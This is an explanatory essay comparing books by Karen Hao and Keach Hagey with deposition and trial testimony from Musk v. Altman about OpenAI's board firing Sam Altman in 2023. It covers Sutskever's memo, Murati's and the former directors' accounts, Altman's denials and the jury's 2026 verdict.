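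Hao places the firing in a longer conflict between these camps. Big Think's introduction to an interview with her describes her opening chapter as the story of an ideological rift between Altman's side, which thought only a for-profit company could raise the money for AGI, and those who thought private capital would corrupt the project. In the interview, she traces the first clash to GPT-2, a 2019 language model that OpenAI initially withheld as too dangerous. Her book also covers how Dario Amodei, a research executive, left in late 2020 with several colleagues to found Anthropic. Some of that group had already raised doubts about Altman with the board.

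Murati's role is hard to reconcile with the view that the firing was a revolt by doomers against commerce. In 2020 she ran the division that wanted to sell access to GPT-3, while Amodei's team wanted more time for safety work. Three years later she was the most important witness in the firing and supplied most of the screenshots. Several of her complaints, such as the one about Brockman, had nothing to do with how fast anyone should build AGI.

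Hagey puts more weight on Altman's character. Her biography traces similar accusations back to Loopt, the location-sharing start-up he founded as a young man, where much of the senior management complained to the board that he sometimes said things that weren't true. In her telling, the directors had stopped accepting Altman's explanations by autumn 2023 because of a long series of deceptions, and they acted that November because he was trying to remove one of them in a struggle for control.

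Mowshowitz concludes more bluntly from her reporting that ordinary misconduct by a chief executive caused the firing, and that Altman's allies spread a false story in which safety campaigners had tried to destroy OpenAI. He objects that Hagey's excerpt opens with a dinner at which the investor Peter Thiel warns Altman about "the safety people", because he thinks readers who stop there will get exactly the wrong idea. Mowshowitz worries about AI catastrophe, so he has an interest in clearing people who share that worry. But most of the complaints in both books support him, because directors of a company that had nothing to do with AI would also object to a chief executive who misquoted the lawyers and lied about what other directors had said.

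He goes too far in saying that either the board had a duty to fire Altman or its members are lying about what happened. Honest directors can trust second-hand evidence too much. They can also face conduct that justifies a dismissal but doesn't require one, which was roughly WilmerHale's view.

AGI is still part of the explanation. Sutskever's remark about the button makes sense only at a company trying to build AGI, and Mowshowitz himself writes that Altman's behaviour left the board no choice as the stakes rose. The directors' beliefs about AGI probably did not cause their complaints against Altman, but they made it harder to keep a chief executive the board distrusted. A board with less at stake might have tried Toner's twelve months of goals before firing him.

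## How did OpenAI and the participants respond, and does sworn testimony support the books?

In April 2025, before either book was out, Altman wrote on X that he and OpenAI had taken part in only two of the coming books about them. He added that no book would get everything right, "especially when some people are so intent on twisting things", but that these two authors were trying to. Mashable identified the two as Hagey and the technology journalist Ashlee Vance, and said Hao was the author he had left out.

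Hao thinks the post helped her book. She told Big Think that only three such books were coming, so Altman was in effect telling people not to read hers, and that this brought it a lot of attention. She said OpenAI "has not responded at all". She suspects the company of trying to use good news to draw attention away from the book, though a company of that size would probably put out many press releases anyway.

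In his post, Altman named no error in Hao's book, which was still a month from publication. He posted it after The Wall Street Journal had printed Hagey's excerpt, with its stories about the safety approvals and the remark about McCauley. He did not confirm those stories, but he praised Hagey's effort when he already knew the worst of what she had written about the firing, so he can hardly have counted her among the people twisting things.

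### Why a lawsuit about a charity produced evidence about the firing

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued Altman, Brockman and the company in 2024. He accused them of abandoning the nonprofit's charitable mission and enriching themselves. The firing was a side issue, but a magistrate judge ruled it relevant, so lawyers could question the participants about it under oath.

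Musk wanted the court to remove Altman, and his lawyers looked for evidence that Altman was dishonest. OpenAI's lawyers tried to show that the directors who fired him had acted hastily on gossip. Neither side was trying to give a balanced history, but together they asked many of the questions that a sceptical reader of the books would want answered.

### Sutskever on Hagey's account of him

Sutskever gave his deposition on 1 October 2025, and Hagey's excerpt was one of the exhibits. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said he was not familiar with the article, had not spoken to Hagey for it and did not know who had.

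Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, read Sutskever two sentences from "The Optimist" about his state of mind. In the first, Hagey wrote that Sutskever had been waiting for board dynamics that would allow Altman's replacement. Sutskever said this was correct, explaining that he had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam" and that a series of quick departures had produced one. In the second, Hagey wrote that the staff's reaction astounded Sutskever because he had expected them to cheer. Sutskever said he had not expected them to cheer, but had not expected strong feelings either way.

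Sutskever's first answer is unusually good corroboration if, as his testimony suggests, he was not Hagey's source. The mistake about cheering is small and easy to make when a reporter learns secondhand what someone expected.

Eddy then asked how long he had been planning to propose Altman's removal. Sutskever objected to the word "planning", because removal had not been feasible earlier, but said he had been considering it for "at least a year". At the trial in May 2026, he described thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Some press reports said he had spent a year gathering evidence, but in his deposition he said that he collected the supporting screenshots only after the independent directors asked for them.

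Sutskever also said he thought Toner's paper praising Anthropic was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish. He discussed her possible departure with Altman and, at least at one point, supported it. By his own account, he was already considering Altman's removal at that time, and losing Toner would have made that harder. He may have meant what he said about her, or he may have been avoiding suspicion. Either way, he had given Altman reason to expect agreement when Altman told him that McCauley wanted Toner gone.

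### The 52-page memo and what Sutskever had not checked

Sutskever's memo on Altman was 52 pages long. He testified that the independent directors had asked him to prepare it, and that the request most likely came from D'Angelo, who asked whether he had screenshots. On the first page, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against each other. He confirmed that this was his view at the time and that he thought the right response was "termination".

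Sutskever sent the memo only to the independent directors because he felt that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". This supports Hagey's description of him as afraid of being found out, though not quite that he was terrified. He also confirmed the disappearing email and said he was worried about leaks. His lawyers have a copy of a second memo, about Brockman, but had not given it to Musk's side. At the end of the day's testimony, the lawyers argued about whether anyone had properly asked for it.

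Eddy's questions about the Altman memo did real damage. Most or all of the screenshots, Sutskever said, had come from Murati. She went through the examples and asked each time whom he had consulted:

- Sutskever had written that Y Combinator pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this, and she was relaying a conversation with Lightcap, the chief operating officer. Sutskever did not ask Lightcap.
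- He had written that the payments company Stripe "essentially fired" Brockman. Murati told him that too, and it did not occur to him to ask Brockman.
- In a section on GPT-4 Turbo he accused Altman of lying about the opinion of Jason Kwon, the lawyer whom Altman had cited. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon. He did not know whether the model had gone through the DSB, or whether Altman had wanted it to.
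- Under the heading "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback", he described how Diane Yoon, the head of human resources, came to sit in on Murati's meetings with Altman. He had not spoken to Yoon.

"I fully believed the information that Mira was giving me," he said. When Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view about GPT-4 Turbo, he answered no. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" and now saw second-hand knowledge as an invitation to investigate further.

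The memo suggested people the directors might talk to, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. Sutskever did not know whether anyone had followed this up, and he recalled no discussion with the other directors about interviewing them. This is a serious gap, because a few of those conversations could have substantiated the memo's weakest claims or shown that they should be dropped. The need for secrecy partly excuses it, but less so for the claim about GPT-4 Turbo, because DSB records could presumably have shown whether the review took place.

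Some of the memo drew on Sutskever's own experience. Asked what Altman had lied about in the dispute over Pachocki, Sutskever answered that Altman had been telling him and Pachocki "conflicting things about the way the company would be run". He also blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Dario Amodei's demands to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. That complaint was about indecision, and Sutskever thought Altman should have refused outright.

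Sutskever's interests make his testimony more believable, if anything, because they gave him reason to soften his criticism of Altman. He still had a stake in OpenAI, which had grown in value since he left, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. He conceded a good deal about his method and said that the process of removing Altman "was rushed" because the board was inexperienced in board matters, but he did not take back the accusation of lying. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Sutskever confirmed he had written the memo when he was questioned again in court the following May. He said he later signed the employees' letter to try to save the company from destruction.

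When Eddy asked about Anthropic, Sutskever recalled a proposal, made that weekend, for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first approach. The directors held a call with Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and at least one other person from Anthropic, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended quickly. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea, and remembered Toner as the most supportive director. He said the proposal came after the firing, when the directors had no permanent chief executive and a staff in revolt, so it is poor evidence of why they fired Altman.

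Farrow and Marantz's investigation for The New Yorker, which also drew on more than 100 interviews, brought the memos to a wider public in April 2026. The Trichordist's *@RonanFarrow and @AndrewMarantz*, a blog post about the article, says the alleged pattern of misleading statements and evasiveness particularly involved AI safety and governance. The passages Eddy chose are mostly about quarrels between executives. The 52-page document could contain both, and a lawyer defending OpenAI would have reason to select the quarrels.

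### Murati's two positions

The court played Murati's recorded testimony on 6 May 2026. Much of the memo had come from her, so her testimony was the closest the trial came to checking the memo with its source. Peters (2026) reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* that Murati said Altman had falsely told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB. According to Tokenfeed, a news aggregator, she contacted Kwon and then made sure the model went through the DSB anyway.

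If that is right, it answers the question that Sutskever could not, and it partly helps Altman. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo put a harsher version to David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, asking him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said that none was needed. Schizer replied that a board cannot accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Murati's testimony supports only the claim that Altman made the false statement. By her account, she kept it from leading to a release without a review.

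Mira Murati's broader complaint was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She said he created chaos, set executives against each other, undermined her as technology chief and was at times deceptive. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that she nevertheless wanted him to stay as chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification of the firing. She said OpenAI "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

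In 2024, Murati called the Times' account of her role a search for a scapegoat and said that she had fought the firing. Her testimony fits her claim that she fought the firing better than it fits the scapegoat complaint, because she did tell people that Altman deceived her, and the directors used what she supplied, whether or not she wanted them to act on it. Field (2026) writes in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that Murati's documents "mostly confuse her own story". Field also reports Toner's criticism that Murati "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner presumably meant that Murati was waiting to see which way things would go when her own choice would do much to decide the outcome.

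Murati explained herself again in June 2026, at a Bloomberg technology conference. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI would have “imploded” without Altman’s 2023 return, ex-CTO Mira Murati says* (2026) summarises her as calling the board's decision potentially catastrophic and saying that she had to act fast. She also argued that AI governance should not depend on any one person's character. Her explanation is about the damage from Altman's sudden removal, so she could hold it and still distrust him, even if every complaint in the memo was true.

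### What the former directors said

Toner's recorded testimony matches Hagey's order of events. She said a starting point for the decision was when Sutskever contacted her with his concerns. She also said there was "no one single cause" and that the directors spoke among themselves of "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight.

Toner was also frank about the weaknesses of the safety reviews that Altman had allegedly misreported. Lopatto (2026), covering the trial live for The Verge, reported her saying that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Toner compared making AI models to alchemy, with no clear-cut way to test whether they are safe. Even a true report that the DSB had approved something would therefore have given the directors weaker evidence of safety than it seemed to. This makes the DSB incidents less alarming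 as near misses, but the failures of candour are just as troubling.

McCauley testified by video on 7 May. She described "buckets of concerns": resistance to oversight, lies, and what senior leaders were telling the board. She also described "repeated crisis events" stemming from Altman's behaviour and "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She said the directors were also hearing that other people at OpenAI had begun to copy his dishonesty. *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the jury heard of a "toxic culture of lying". McCauley said that after the firing, the directors heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup".

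Toner and McCauley may well have been among the books' sources. If so, they repeated their accounts under penalty of perjury, but they are not new witnesses. Shivon Zilis, who left the board months before the firing, is closer to a new witness. She testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT had been released without any communication with the board, and that she had raised concerns about Altman internally in "a couple of instances". Mowshowitz had counted her as Altman's ally, but she is hardly neutral, since she works for Musk and has four children with him.

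### Altman's answer

Altman testified on 12 May. Molo listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had sworn that he lied to or misled them, and asked whether he agreed. Altman replied that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree, according to The Mendocino Voice. He called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Molo also challenged his 2023 statement to a Senate committee that he had no equity in OpenAI, because he had not mentioned an indirect interest. The directors had made a similar complaint about the Startup Fund.

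Altman criticised the board's handling of the firing and spoke of "misunderstandings". ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* quotes him as saying, "I was not trying to deceive the board." This denies only intent, so someone who had made several false statements by mistake could honestly say it. The denial is more plausible for the GPT-4 approvals than for the opinions he attributed to Kwon and McCauley.

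The table sets five claims from the books beside the testimony.

| Claim in the books | Sworn evidence | How the claim stands |
|---|---|---|
| Sutskever waited for a board that would let him replace Altman (Hagey) | Sutskever called this correct and had considered removal for at least a year | Confirmed by the man himself |
| Sutskever expected the staff to cheer (Hagey) | He expected no strong feelings either way | Corrected |
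| Altman gave Sutskever and Pachocki conflicting promises (both books) | Sutskever said Altman told the two of them conflicting things | Supported first-hand, by one party to the dispute |
| Altman falsely told Murati that the lawyers had cleared GPT-4 Turbo to skip the DSB (Hagey) | Murati said his statement was untrue; Sutskever knew of it only from her | Supported by the person he told |
| Altman brought the head of human resources to Murati's meetings after she criticised him (Hagey) | Sutskever put this in his memo but never asked Yoon about it | Plausible, but his version rests on Murati |

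### The verdict

The jury rejected Musk's case on 18 May 2026 after less than two hours. The nine advisory jurors unanimously found that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted their finding and dismissed the claims, as Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports. The verdict form covered only the time limit, according to The Decoder (2026), so the jurors did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charity.

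The jury decided nothing about the firing either. OpenAI won, but the jury did not find that Altman had been candid with his board, or that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley were wrong about him. Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit. If he wins and gets a new trial, the new jury would have to decide what Altman and Brockman owed the charity, but it could do so without deciding whether the board was right to fire Altman.
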